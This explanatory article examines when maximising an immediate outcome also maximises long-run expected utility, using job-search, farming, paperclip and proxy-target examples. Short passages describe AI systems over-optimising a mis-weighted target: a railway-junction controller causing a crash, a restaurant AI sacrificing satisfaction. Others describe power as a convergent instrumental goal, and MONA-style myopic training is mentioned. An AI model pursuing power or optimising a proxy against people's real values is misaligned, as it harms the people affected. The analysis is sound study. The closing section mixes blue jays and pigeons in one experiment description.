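# When maximising the immediate outcome also maximises long-run expected utility

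## Immediate-outcome rules and long-run expected utility

An agent making a series of choices follows an immediate-outcome rule, or myopic rule, if it always takes the option with the highest expected value of some quantity that it can measure right after the choice, called the rule's target quantity. A shopkeeper who sets each day's prices to earn the most that day follows such a rule, with the day's profit as the target. So does a doctor who always prescribes whatever brings a fever down fastest. *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (2007) describes a myopic policy for a radio device that must pick one of several channels in each time slot. The device takes the channel with the highest expected reward in that slot and ignores how the pick affects later slots.

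An agent that maximises the immediate outcome needs no forecast beyond the next step. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain that if each action affects only the reward that immediately follows, an agent can maximise the total by maximising each reward separately. They add that, in general, maximising the immediate reward can cut off access to later ones.

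Research on when the rule of maximising the immediate outcome is harmless is spread across decision theory, operations research, statistics and ethics. A recent branch studies AI agents that people have designed or trained to look one step ahead. One argument for the rule is that an agent may safely follow it if no other property of the universe could yield more expected utility than the target quantity. A reader needs a few terms to judge that argument, or any particular rule.

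### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each step of a sequential decision problem, the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, illustrate these terms with a firm. The state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, such as the firm's stock levels and its competitors' prices. The action is what the manager decides, here the firm's current prices and its orders for new stock. The reward is a number that scores the step, here the current profit.

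Sutton and Barto require a state to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, if customers still resent last year's price rise, the state must include that price rise. Someone who leaves it out may wrongly conclude that two choices have the same aftermath.

A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every state. Sutton and Barto's example is a can-collecting robot whose state is the charge of its battery, high or low. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, but the first half alone is not, because it gives no action for a low charge.

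The discount factor, written γ (economists often write β), makes it possible to add up rewards that arrive at different times. It is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 due in two steps counts for 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 now. If γ is below 1, the total stays finite even when the rewards never stop. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

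Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give three reasons for discounting later rewards: impatience, the risk that the agent never collects them, and a standard of value that changes over time, as it does under inflation. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of ending the interaction, the agent reaches a reward two steps away with probability 0.81, which is exactly the weight that γ = 0.9 gives it. It is useful to know whether a given γ represents risk or impatience, because the risk depends on the situation and can change with it, while impatience is part of what the agent wants.

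### Expected utility over whole futures

The long-run expected utility of a policy, meaning a way of choosing now and later, is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the whole futures it could lead to. If a policy leads to a future worth 20 with probability 0.7 and one worth 5 with probability 0.3, its expected utility is 15.5. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the usual aim as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

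That formulation assumes that the utility of a future is a sum of rewards, which it need not be. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are conditions on preferences between gambles under which a person acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. Applied to whole histories, the axioms guarantee that each history has a utility, but they don't specify how that utility divides into steps. If the past never changes how the agent ranks possible futures, then each step adds a reward to the utility and also multiplies the weight of everything after it. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

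Wolfgang Schwarz's *Aggregating utility across time* (2024) shows how adding up utility over the stages of a life can go wrong. A long, barely tolerable life of eleven stages worth 1 each totals 11, so it ranks above a short, happy life of one stage worth 10, though it is surely not irrational to prefer the short one. Subtracting 2 from every stage normally leaves the meaning of a utility scale unchanged, but here it reverses the ranking, giving the long life −11 and the short one 8. So when choices affect how long the future lasts, adding up rewards is an assumption that needs checking.

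### Continuation value

The continuation value of a choice is the expected utility still obtainable from the state it leads to. Sargent and Stachurski introduce the idea with an unemployed worker who has two periods left. The worker may accept a wage offer for both periods, or refuse it, live on unemployment pay this period and receive a new offer next period. Suppose the offer is 6, unemployment pay is 4, and the next offer will be 6 or 14 with equal probability. Accepting leaves a continuation value of 6, while refusing leaves 10, the average of 6 and 14. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, accepting is worth 6 + 5.4 = 11.4 and refusing is worth 4 + 9 = 13. A worker who considers only this period's pay accepts, because 6 is more than 4.

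(Sargent and Stachurski themselves use "continuation value" for the whole 13, current unemployment pay included. For judging a one-step rule the narrower sense is handier, because it keeps the present reward and the future apart.)

In symbols, the best action *a* in state *s* is the one that maximises

r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the utility still obtainable from there and E is the expectation. An agent who maximises immediate reward keeps the first term and drops the second. Dropping it does no harm as long as it would not have changed the choice.

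Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* makes the same distinction without symbols, using "reward" for what is good immediately and "value" for what is good in the long run. A state may bring little reward but still have a high value because better states regularly follow it. They add that rewards come more or less directly from the environment, while an agent must repeatedly estimate values. Much of the practical appeal of a one-step rule is that it avoids this estimation.

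### A field in good or poor condition

A small example shows most of the difficulties. A farmer has a field in either good or poor condition, and each season the farmer either grows a crop on it or tends it.

| Condition now | Action | Reward this season | Condition next season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Crop | 10 | Poor |
| Good | Tend | 6 | Good |
| Poor | Crop | 2 | Poor |
| Poor | Tend | 0 | Good |

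With two states and two actions in each, the farmer has four non-random policies: always crop, always tend, crop only when the field is good, or crop only when it is poor. Cropping gives the higher immediate reward in both states, 10 against 6 in a good field and 2 against 0 in a poor one, so a farmer who maximises immediate reward always crops. Starting from a good field, that farmer gets 10 in the first season and 2 in every later season. Whether this is the best policy depends on γ.

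### Three meanings of "immediate outcome"

So far, "immediate outcome" has meant the reward that arrives now. People also use the phrase for the level of some quantity in the state just reached, and for someone's assessment of the choice. A farmer could farm quite differently depending on which of the three they maximise.

An immediate outcome can be the level of a quantity, such as the condition of the soil at the start of next season. A farmer who maximises that level always tends the field, since tending leaves it good whatever condition it was in. An investor's wealth after a trade and the number of patients alive after a treatment are also levels. Levels can be turned into rewards by counting each change as a reward. If wealth goes from 100 to 130 and then to 90, the rewards are +30 and −40, and their sum, −10, is the final level minus the first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that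 utility takes this form when an agent cares only about where a history starts and ends. Even after this conversion, it is not safe to choose the largest gain at each step, because the largest gain today may lead away from the highest level at the end.

Suppose an agronomist scores each of the farmer's decisions as soon as the farmer makes it, and the farmer always chooses the option with the highest score. The score is immediate, but the agronomist may have thought twenty seasons ahead before giving it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this arrangement to train AI systems. Their agent maximises only the score of its current action, which combines the instantaneous reward with an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Any foresight in that estimate comes from the overseer. Maximising the immediate outcome can therefore be enough if the outcome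 is the agronomist's score but not if it is the harvest, so anyone who claims that it is enough has to specify which outcome they mean.

### What the rule is not

An agent can be short-sighted without following an immediate-outcome rule. *Human irrationality* (2021), which models how people depart from ideal planning, separates two forms of short sight. In one, the person plans a fixed number of steps ahead, weights them equally and ignores everything beyond. In the other, the person considers the whole future but with a lowered discount factor γ. The first becomes maximisation of immediate reward when the horizon is one step, and the second does when γ is 0, but otherwise the two behave differently.

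In the job search example, a worker who plans two periods ahead and weights them equally refuses the offer, because accepting yields 6 + 6 = 12 and refusing yields 4 + 10 = 14. The one-step worker accepts it. Short-horizon planning is a standard engineering tool for this reason. Warren Powell's *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) presents it as the fallback for problems where continuation values are too hard to approximate well. The agent solves a simplified model of the near future and acts on the result.

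Heavy discounting is different again. With γ = 0.4 accepting is worth 8.4 and refusing 8, so a strongly discounting worker accepts, just as the one-step worker does. But let next period's offer be 20 or 40 instead of 6 or 14. Refusing is now worth 4 + 12 = 16, and it would still win at γ = 0.1, by 7 to 6.6. No future offer, however large, would move the worker who looks only at current pay. (If an agent's utility really has γ = 0, the rule is right by definition. The case of interest is an agent who cares about later steps and looks at only one.)

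The word "myopic" has other meanings in economics. Under the economist Mordecai Kurz's 1987 definition, a decision rule is myopic if the choice depends only on present outside conditions and ignores any information about future ones. Kannai, Selden and Wei (2012), in *Characterizing Myopic Intertemporal Demand*, apply this definition to consumers who plan their spending over several periods, and show that a plan can be myopic and still maximise lifetime utility. For example, a consumer with 100 to spend, whose utility is the logarithm of consumption now plus the logarithm of consumption later, does best by spending 50 in each period, whatever the later price turns out to be. That consumer can ignore future prices but is not maximising present enjoyment, which would mean spending all 100 at once. Kurz's definition concerns the information used in a choice, whereas an immediate-outcome rule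 concerns the quantity the agent maximises. Kannai and colleagues also mention a third use, from Robert Strotz's 1956 work, for a person who plans ahead but overlooks that their own preferences will change.

Computer scientists tend to call a procedure "greedy" if it uses only local or immediate considerations. Sutton and Barto point out that a greedy policy can be optimal if the agent scores the next state by its true long-run value, since that value already accounts for everything that can follow. So looking only one step ahead is a mistake only when the quantity the agent evaluates there is a poor guide to the rest of the future.

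### Questions for judging a rule

Anyone who has to decide whether an immediate-outcome rule is good enough in a given case faces these questions:

1. Could some other property of the world yield more expected utility than the target quantity, and if none could, would that be enough to justify the rule?
2. What state does each choice leave behind, and do the continuation values ever differ by enough to reverse the ranking by immediate score?
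3. Does the problem have a structure that makes the one-step rule exact?
4. If gains and losses compound, as in repeated investment and gambling, which one-step quantity serves the long run, if any does?
5. Do some choices bring information that would improve later ones?
6. If the conditions for exactness only nearly hold, how much expected utility can the agent lose?
7. Is there a better quantity to put in place of the present target?
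8. Do the choices affect the agent's power, its chances of survival, or distant events that nobody can foresee?
9. If the agent is an AI system that its designers meant to look one step ahead, does it really do so, and at what cost?

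## The argument that nothing else could matter more

Let X be the target quantity of an immediate-outcome rule, for example a shopkeeper's profit today. The argument for following the rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If raising some other property Y of the world could yield more expected utility than raising X, the agent should pursue Y instead.
2. No such property exists.
3. So the agent need only compare its options by their immediate X and take the one with the most.

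The wording is a reconstruction, because no published source seems to set out all three steps. The closest match to the first premise is a remark in Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an encyclopedia article on the plans that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to adopt. If an AI wants only paperclips, and one plan would get it some but another would get it more, the article leaves the first plan off the list.

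Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because it only requires the agent to prefer more expected utility to less. Premise 2 is harder to assess, because an agent chooses between whole options, each of which combines some amount of X with some amount of everything else. The claim that nothing outranks X can mean at least four things, and the conclusion follows from only some of them.

### X is the only thing that matters

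Suppose that utility depends only on X and always rises with it. A quiz contestant who cares only about tonight's prize money is in this position. If one box holds £400 and another holds £300, the contestant should take the £400, whether or not the fourth hundred pounds means as much to them as the first. In symbols, U = f(X) for some increasing function f, so the option with the most X also has the most utility. The argument is valid here, as long as the agent knows for certain how much X each option will bring.

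Few real targets meet this condition, which requires that utility not depend on other goods or on later effects. If the contestant would also like to win next week, and taking the £400 would lose them their place on the show, their utility doesn't depend only on tonight's money.

It is much easier to show that more X is always better, other things being equal. The separability chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines a tenant who cares about the size, location and cost of a flat. Of two flats with the same size and location, the tenant always prefers the cheaper one. If the tenant's ranking on each attribute stays the same whatever the other attributes are, the tenant's preferences are "weakly separable". But a tenant who chose by rent alone would take 5 square metres for £499 over 60 square metres for £500. The preference for lower rent only settles the choice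 between flats that are alike in everything else.

Some preferences fail even this weak condition. The same chapter describes someone who wants four people, including themselves, to be equally happy. This person prefers happiness levels of (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), but prefers (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Raising the fourth person from 2 to 8 makes things worse in the first case and better in the second, so the fourth person's happiness would be a poor target even with everything else fixed.

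### A unit of X is worth more than a unit of Y

Someone who accepts that other things matter may still hold that X matters most, in the sense that a unit of X is worth more than a unit of anything else. Let utility be U = 3X + 2Y, and write each option as a pair (X, Y). The option (10, 0) scores 30 and (9, 5) scores 37. The premise is true, since 3 is more than 2, but an agent who maximises X takes (10, 0) and gets 7 less utility, so the argument is invalid on this reading.

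Whether the premise holds depends on the choice of units. If the agent measures Y in tens, a unit of Y is worth 20 and outranks X, though nothing in the world has changed. The premise also depends on how finely the agent divides the world into properties. Suppose there are three other goods, each worth 2 a unit. None of them outranks X, but giving up one unit of X to gain one unit of each is better by 3.

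Dividing too finely can cause the opposite mistake. In the textbook's example, the tenant scores a small central flat at −2 and a large suburban one at 0. The tenant then adds "short commute" and "can get up later" to the list of advantages, and the scores change to 0 and −2. But both advantages are part of what makes the location good, so the tenant has counted the location three times.

Fixed weights make sense only if utility is a sum of separate contributions from each attribute. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, if at least three attributes matter, complete and transitive preferences fit such a sum exactly when they are "strongly separable" (leaving aside a technical condition for uncountably many combinations). Strong separability means that the attributes two options share never affect which option is better. A tenant violates it by preferring a central 50-square-metre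 flat to a 40-square-metre flat at the beach when both cost £500, but the beach flat when both cost £400. A beach location therefore doesn't add a fixed amount to that tenant's utility.

(The word has another use in decision theory. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) concerns separability across states of the world. Whether a commuter prefers the train to cycling if it rains should not, on that principle, depend on what would happen if it stayed dry. That is a condition on attitudes to uncertainty, and Debreu's is a condition on how goods combine.)

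Even when utility is an exact sum, the agent needs to know how much Y it must give up to get more X. With U = 3X + 2Y, choosing by X is safe if giving up a unit of X never yields more than 1.5 units of Y. In the example above, it yielded five. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a case in which a partial target works perfectly. Two goods x and y share a budget, x + y ≤ 5, and utility is x + 2y. Each unit of y takes the place of one unit of x and adds twice as much utility, so an agent who maximises y alone also maximises utility.

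Neth's other main example uses the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, where neither good can be negative and each extra unit of a good uses more of the budget than the last. Let x be happiness, y be beauty, and utility be their sum. A world at (3, 3) has utility 6. An agent who maximises happiness alone raises it to about 4.25, which leaves no beauty, so utility falls to about 4.25.

Giving happiness a larger weight doesn't fix this. With U = 3x + 2y and the same budget, maximising x alone yields a utility of about 12.7, while the best available mixture, near (3.6, 3), yields about 16.8. Maximising x sacrifices too much beauty for the last bit of happiness, since the agent could gain a whole unit of beauty by giving up 0.08 units of happiness.

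Even if Y is added to the target, the agent can still choose the worse outcome if the weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that include everything people care about but give it the wrong weights. Suppose that people value 2a + b and the agent maximises a + 2b. Given a choice between (10, 0) and (0, 8), the agent takes the second, because its target scores the first at 10 and the second at 16. People would score the first at 20 and the second at 8.

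Their theorem on this covers any bounded set of possible outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no available change would raise one attribute without lowering another. For every efficient outcome, some target rises with every attribute and has its maximum at that outcome, or as close to it as the available outcomes allow. One of their examples is an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose target depends on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some way of weighing the two leads it to serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The theorem shows that such targets exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it does not show how likely they are.

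### Any gain in X beats any gain in Y

In a stronger version of premise 2, the smallest gain in X outweighs the largest gain in Y. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same. An agent with these priorities prefers (10, 0) to (9, 5), and even to (9, 5,000,000).

The conclusion now follows, except when options tie on X. An agent who looks only at X has no preference between (10, 0) and (10, 5), and may take the worse one. Letting Y break ties fixes this.

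Lexical priority is much harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain, because it conflicts with continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on which expected utility rests. If an agent ranks three outcomes as best, middle and worst, continuity requires that a gamble between the best and the worst is better than getting the middle outcome for certain when the chance of the worst is small enough, and worse when that chance is large enough.

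Suppose the best outcome is (10, 5), the middle one is (10, 0) and the worst is (9, 0). An agent who compares expected X first will always choose a certain (10, 0) over any gamble between the other two, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 9 pulls expected X below 10. Continuity therefore fails.

This is a difficulty for the argument, because its premises are about expected utility. If an agent's preferences violate continuity, we cannot assign each outcome a single number so that the agent always maximises the expected value of that number. The agent then has no expected utility in the ordinary sense, so premise 2 does not refer to anything.

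Lexical priority is also hard to live by. Someone who gave survival lexical priority would consider other things only when their options carried the same risk of dying, which would almost never happen because almost everything a person does changes that risk slightly. For example, they would never cross the road just because the restaurant on the other side had better food.

A defender could ask for something weaker. Suppose that X comes in whole units, Y always lies between 0 and 100, and U = 1000X + Y. This ordinary utility function ranks outcomes that are certain exactly as lexical priority does, because one unit of X outweighs the largest possible difference in Y. But it ranks gambles differently. Suppose an agent at (10, 0) is offered a gamble that leads to (9, 0) if it fails and (10, 5) if it succeeds. An agent who maximises expected U should accept if the chance of failure is below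 about one in 200, while an agent who maximises expected X would refuse.

### X is the best single predictor of utility

People often choose a target because it has tracked what they care about better than anything else they could measure. A university department may count publications, for example, because departments that publish more tend to do better research. Read this way, premise 2 is a statistical claim, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between a measurable proxy and the real objective, in some reference set of cases, does not imply that the policy that maximises the expected proxy also maximises expected value.

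A correlation between two quantities may not show what would happen if someone changed one of them. A barometer may be the best single predictor of tomorrow's weather, but moving its needle to "fair" does not improve the weather. A decision depends on the expected consequences of each policy, and data on how two quantities have varied together may contain little information about those consequences.

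Maximisation also selects extreme cases, where a correlation may give no guidance. Suppose twenty options have X running from 1 to 20. Utility equals X for the first nineteen and is 0 for the twentieth. The correlation between X and utility is 0.71, which is high by most standards, but the option with the most X has the lowest utility.

Cross and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for any finite set of outcomes. If people consider no outcome perfect and don't value all outcomes equally, a target that misvalues just one outcome can still lead a strong enough optimiser to the worst one. They illustrate this with an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which is a crash. The system scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 1. Its scores match people's values for the first three settings,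 but it causes the crash because that setting has the highest score.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that when an agent maximises an estimate of utility, its loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if the estimate does not greatly underrate at least one good option. The second is the largest amount by which the estimate overrates any option, good or bad. In the example with twenty options, X underrates nothing, but it overrates the twentieth option by 20, and the agent loses 19 by choosing it. An average measure of accuracy can therefore be very misleading, because a maximiser will choose a badly overrated option even if there is only one.

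The same thing happens gradually with the publication count. In Neth's example, research improves at first as the department publishes more. Then its members start to spend less time on whatever the count doesn't measure, such as originality, and publish many variations of the same paper. Anyone who relies on a correlation therefore needs evidence about the options the agent will pick once it is maximising X, and records from before it started may not include any of them.

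### When outcomes are uncertain

Of the four readings, only the first supports the conclusion without giving up expected utility, and it does so for outcomes the agent can foresee with certainty. An uncertain agent has to use expected X, and the option with the most expected X may not have the most expected utility, even if X is the only thing that matters.

Suppose that an agent cares only about money and its utility is the natural logarithm of the amount, so that each doubling adds the same utility. The agent can choose between 100 for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 250 or 1. The gamble has a higher expected amount, 125.5, but a lower expected utility: 2.8, the average of 5.5 and 0, compared with 4.6 for the certain 100. To this agent, the gamble is worth the same as about 16 for certain.

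*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a lottery that pays £1000 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so its expected payoff is £200. For someone who assigns utilities of 0 to £0, 1 to £100 and 4 to £1000, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8, so £100 for certain is better.

Knowing the order of outcomes from worst to best is not enough to choose between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two gambles, one with an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 and the other with an even chance of 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the 5 becomes 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble's average rises to 5, making it the better gamble. So an agent who knows only that utility rises with X cannot tell which gamble to take.

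Expected X always gives the right answer if each extra unit of X adds the same amount of utility. The shape of the utility function also doesn't matter if one option is at least as likely as the other to reach every level of X. For example, a ticket with a 0.6 probability of winning £50 is better than one with a 0.4 probability for anyone who likes money. Outside such cases, the agent needs to know how curved its utility function is.

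### Ten paperclips or a machine

There is another gap between the premises and the conclusion, even if everything is certain and utility is linear. Philosophers distinguish final value, which something has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because of what it leads to. Premise 2 is most plausible as a claim about final value, but deciding what to do requires considering both kinds of value.

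Suppose an agent gives final value only to paperclips, and counts every paperclip it will ever have equally. It can take ten paperclips now, or a machine that makes five a day for thirty days. The machine will make 150. But an agent that chooses by how many paperclips it will have immediately afterwards takes the ten, because the machine won't have made any yet.

This agent values only paperclips, yet it would still miss out on 140 of them. The mistake is that premise 2 uses "paperclips" to mean the total over the whole future, which is what the agent values, while the conclusion uses it to mean the number the agent has today.

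Discounting helps only if it is severe. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.9, the machine is worth about 43 paperclips now if it delivers its first five a day after the choice. Its value falls to ten only when γ drops to about two thirds.

Many researchers think that power, like machines, has this kind of value. They consider it what Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls a "convergent instrumental goal", something useful for a wide range of final goals. An agent that places no final value on power may still have good reason to choose it over ten paperclips.

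Ignoring later choices can also leave someone worse off. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The person owns C, and a trader offers to swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C, charging a penny for each swap. Someone who considers each offer separately accepts all three and ends up with C again, three pence poorer.

Someone with the same strange preferences who thinks ahead reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would swap A for C. Accepting A at the second offer therefore means ending up with C and paying three pence in total, which is worse than stopping at B. So they pay one penny and keep B.

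### The defender's reply, and what it costs

A defender of the argument has a good answer to the paperclip example. If owning the machine leads to 150 paperclips, it is a property of the world that yields more expected utility than having ten paperclips now. Premise 2 is then false, so the argument does not support taking the ten.

The reply is correct, but it makes premise 2 much more demanding. Y must now cover every machine, skill, ally and piece of information that might be useful later, as well as anything else the agent values for its own sake. Because agents choose whole options, the premise must also rule out combinations of properties that together outweigh X, even if none does so alone. Premise 2 now amounts to the claim that, at every choice, the option with the most immediate X also has the highest long-run expected utility.

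This makes the argument valid, but only because the premise already contains the conclusion. To establish that premise, someone has to work out where the options lead, which is the calculation the immediate-outcome rule was supposed to avoid. Reflecting on how important X is isn't enough, and neither is the agent's failure to think of a better Y, since an agent that has only compared immediate results has had no reason to look for one.

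The argument can still save effort, because an agent may need to do the long-run calculation only once for a whole class of choices. Suppose the paperclip agent knows that someone will count its paperclips at a fixed deadline, after which they no longer matter. The machine beats ten paperclips in hand only if it can run for more than two days before the deadline. Once the agent has worked this out, it can take the ten whenever it gets this choice in the last two days, without thinking about the future again. The result holds only for the options the agent compared, so if someone offers a machine that makes fifty a day, the agent has to redo the calculation.

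The saving can sometimes justify the rule even when premise 2 is false. Neth compares the utility that an agent loses by maximising a proxy with the utility it would use up in finding out and maximising its true utility. In the example with happiness and beauty, the best available outcome has a utility of about 6.6 and maximising happiness alone yields about 4.25, so the loss is about 2.4. If finding out and maximising its true utility would use up 3, the agent is better off maximising happiness alone. This defence is weaker than the original argument, because anyone who uses it must accept that something else does matter more and must estimate how much the agent loses by ignoring it.

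## Testing the rule by what each choice leaves behind

Anyone who can list a problem's states, actions and rewards can check whether the option with the highest immediate reward always has the highest long-run expected utility too. The check uses an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s.

### The exact condition

Let V*(s) be the highest expected utility that any policy can obtain from state s. Bellman's equation is

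V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E[V*(s′)] ]

The agent takes the action with the highest sum in the brackets and keeps choosing well afterwards.

Call the option with the highest immediate reward m, and let a be any other option. Choosing m costs the agent nothing if

r(s, m) − r(s, a) ≥ γ · ( E[V*(s′) after a] − E[V*(s′) after m] )

The left side is how much more immediate reward m gives than the alternative. The right side is the continuation value the agent gives up by choosing m, discounted by one step. The rule is optimal from every starting point exactly when this inequality holds for every alternative in every state that can arise.

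In the job search example, accepting the offer pays 2 more immediately but gives up 4 in continuation value. With γ = 0.9, the discounted loss is 3.6, which exceeds the immediate gain, so accepting is a mistake. It stops being a mistake when γ falls to 0.5, where the discounted loss equals the gain.

Only differences in continuation value between the options matter, however large the values are. A patient with forty years to live has far more at stake in those years than in one evening's comfort. But if two fever medicines leave the patient with the same prospects, the doctor can choose between them by this evening's comfort alone. The greater importance of the future is therefore not enough to reject an immediate-outcome rule. The options must also lead to different futures, and the difference must be bigger than the immediate lead.

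### Checking one departure at a time

The inequality is awkward to use as it stands, because finding V* means solving the whole problem. Fortunately, it is enough to know the value of the rule itself:

1. For each state, compute V(s), the expected utility of following the rule from there for ever.
2. For each state and each other option, compute the expected utility of taking that option once and following the rule afterwards. This is a one-step deviation.
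3. Compare the two. If some deviation is worth more than V(s), the rule is not optimal. If none is, in any state, the rule is optimal.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) calls the first step policy evaluation. It is easier than finding the best policy because it involves no maximisation. With twenty states, it means solving twenty linear equations. Someone with a simulator but no written model of the problem can estimate the same values from simulated steps.

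The rule is wrong if the agent can raise long-run expected utility by departing from it once. The absence of any such departure does not obviously prove the rule right, because a plan that departs from it many times might do better even if no single departure does. For example, a student might gain nothing from one year of a three-year degree but benefit from completing all three.

Suppose that no single deviation pays in any state, and take a plan that departs from the rule for up to ten steps and then follows it. At the tenth step, the agent makes its last departure, so this is a one-step deviation and the agent can switch back to the rule there without losing anything. Now the last departure is at the ninth step, and the same reasoning removes that one too. Working backwards removes all ten, so the plan was no better than the rule. (The degree doesn't escape this. For a student in the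 third year, finishing is a profitable one-step deviation from a policy of dropping out.)

That leaves plans that keep departing from the rule for ever. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, whatever happens far enough ahead has almost no weight. With rewards between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, everything after the first hundred steps is worth less than 0.003 in total. Suppose an endless plan beat the rule by more than that. It would still beat the rule if the agent went back to the rule after a hundred steps, but the backwards argument shows that this is impossible. The same reasoning works for any margin, however small, if the agent goes back to the rule late enough. If the problem has a fixed last step, the backwards argument is enough, and γ can be 1.

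Without a bound on rewards, the proof can fail. Suppose a borrower's debt grows by 20% a day, the borrower discounts with γ = 0.9 a day, and nobody ever forces repayment. Repaying 100 today costs 100. Repaying tomorrow costs 0.9 × 120 = 108, so no one-step deviation improves on repaying at once. But never repaying costs nothing. Repaying at once therefore passes the test but is not this borrower's best policy, because the debt can grow faster than discounting shrinks it.

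The test also has to cover states that the rule never leads to. Suppose a musician earns 1 a week playing at home. A trip to the city earns nothing that week. Once there, the musician can busk for 1 and go home, or spend an unpaid week on auditions that lead to a job at 100 a week. A musician who follows the immediate-outcome rule never leaves home. Checking only the home state reveals no problem, because one trip followed by busking just loses a week's pay. The profitable deviation is to audition once in the city, which a musician following the rule never visits.

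### The farmer's field, solved

For the farmer, the immediate-outcome rule is to crop every season. This policy is worth 2/(1 − γ) starting from poor condition and 10 + 2γ/(1 − γ) starting from good condition. The difference is 8 for every γ, because the starting condition affects only the first season's income.

Suppose the farmer tends a poor field once. The farmer gives up 2 this season but starts the next with a good field, which is worth 8 more than a poor one. Tending is therefore better than cropping if 8γ > 2, or γ > 0.25. Tending a good field once gives up 4 (6 instead of 10) and also makes the next season's field worth 8 more, so it is better than cropping if γ > 0.5. Always cropping is optimal only if neither change improves on it, which requires γ ≤ 0.25.

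The table gives the value of three policies, first from a good field and then from a poor one. (The remaining policy, tending a good field and cropping a poor one, never does better than all of these.)

| γ | Always crop | Crop when good, tend when poor | Always tend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **10.5 / 2.5** | 10.4 / 2.1 | 7.5 / 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 11.3 / 3.3 | **11.9 / 4.8** | 10 / 4 |
| 0.6 | 13 / 5 | **15.6 / 9.4** | 15 / 9 |
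| 0.9 | 28 / 20 | 52.6 / 47.4 | **60 / 54** |

At γ = 0.9 the immediate-outcome rule does very badly, yielding 28 rather than 60 from a good field and 20 rather than 54 from a poor one. The gain from a single deviation greatly understates this shortfall. Tending a good field once and then going back to cropping is worth 6 + 0.9 × 28 = 31.2, only 3.2 more than cropping throughout.

At γ = 0.6, tending a good field once and then always cropping is worth 13.8, compared with 13 for always cropping, but the best policy still crops good fields. A farmer who restores the field whenever it is poor loses less when it becomes poor, so the difference in continuation value shrinks from 8 to 6.25, and 0.6 × 6.25 is less than the immediate lead of 4. Always tending becomes the best policy only when γ passes two thirds. So a profitable deviation proves that the rule is not optimal, but the farmer has to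 repeat the test on the improved policy to find out what to do instead.

The result also depends on how reliably an action leads to the better state. Suppose tending leaves the field good only with probability p, and otherwise leaves it poor. At γ = 0.9, tending once is worthwhile in a poor field if 7.2p is more than 2, and in a good field if 7.2p is more than 4. If tending works less than about 28% of the time, even this patient farmer should always crop. Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, study the same effect by varying how likely an agent is to reach a delayed reward in models of common decision tasks. They point out that impulsive choices can be beneficial where future rewards are uncertain.

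### Blue jays that wait and blue jays that don't

Animals looking for food face a similar problem, because time spent on one meal delays all the later ones. The biologists Stephens and Anderson (2001) gave captive blue jays economically the same choice in two forms. *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity* (Stevens and Stephens, 2010) describes the experiment in detail.

In the two-option task, a pigeon waited through a fixed interval and then chose between two food pellets after a short delay and four after a longer one. In the patch-leaving task, it waited through the same interval, hopped to a perch, and received two pellets after the short delay. It could then stay for two more or leave and begin the next interval. The experimenters matched the times so that leaving gave the same food in the same time as choosing the smaller option, and staying gave the same food in the same time as choosing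 the larger one. Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024), in *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, used intervals of 30, 60 or 90 seconds, short delays of 5 or 50 seconds, and long delays of 60 or 90 seconds, in twelve combinations.

In the patch-leaving task, the jays tended to choose whichever option, staying or leaving, brought more food per minute over the whole session. In the two-option task, they responded only weakly to differences in this rate, and they took the smaller, sooner meal more often in almost every combination.

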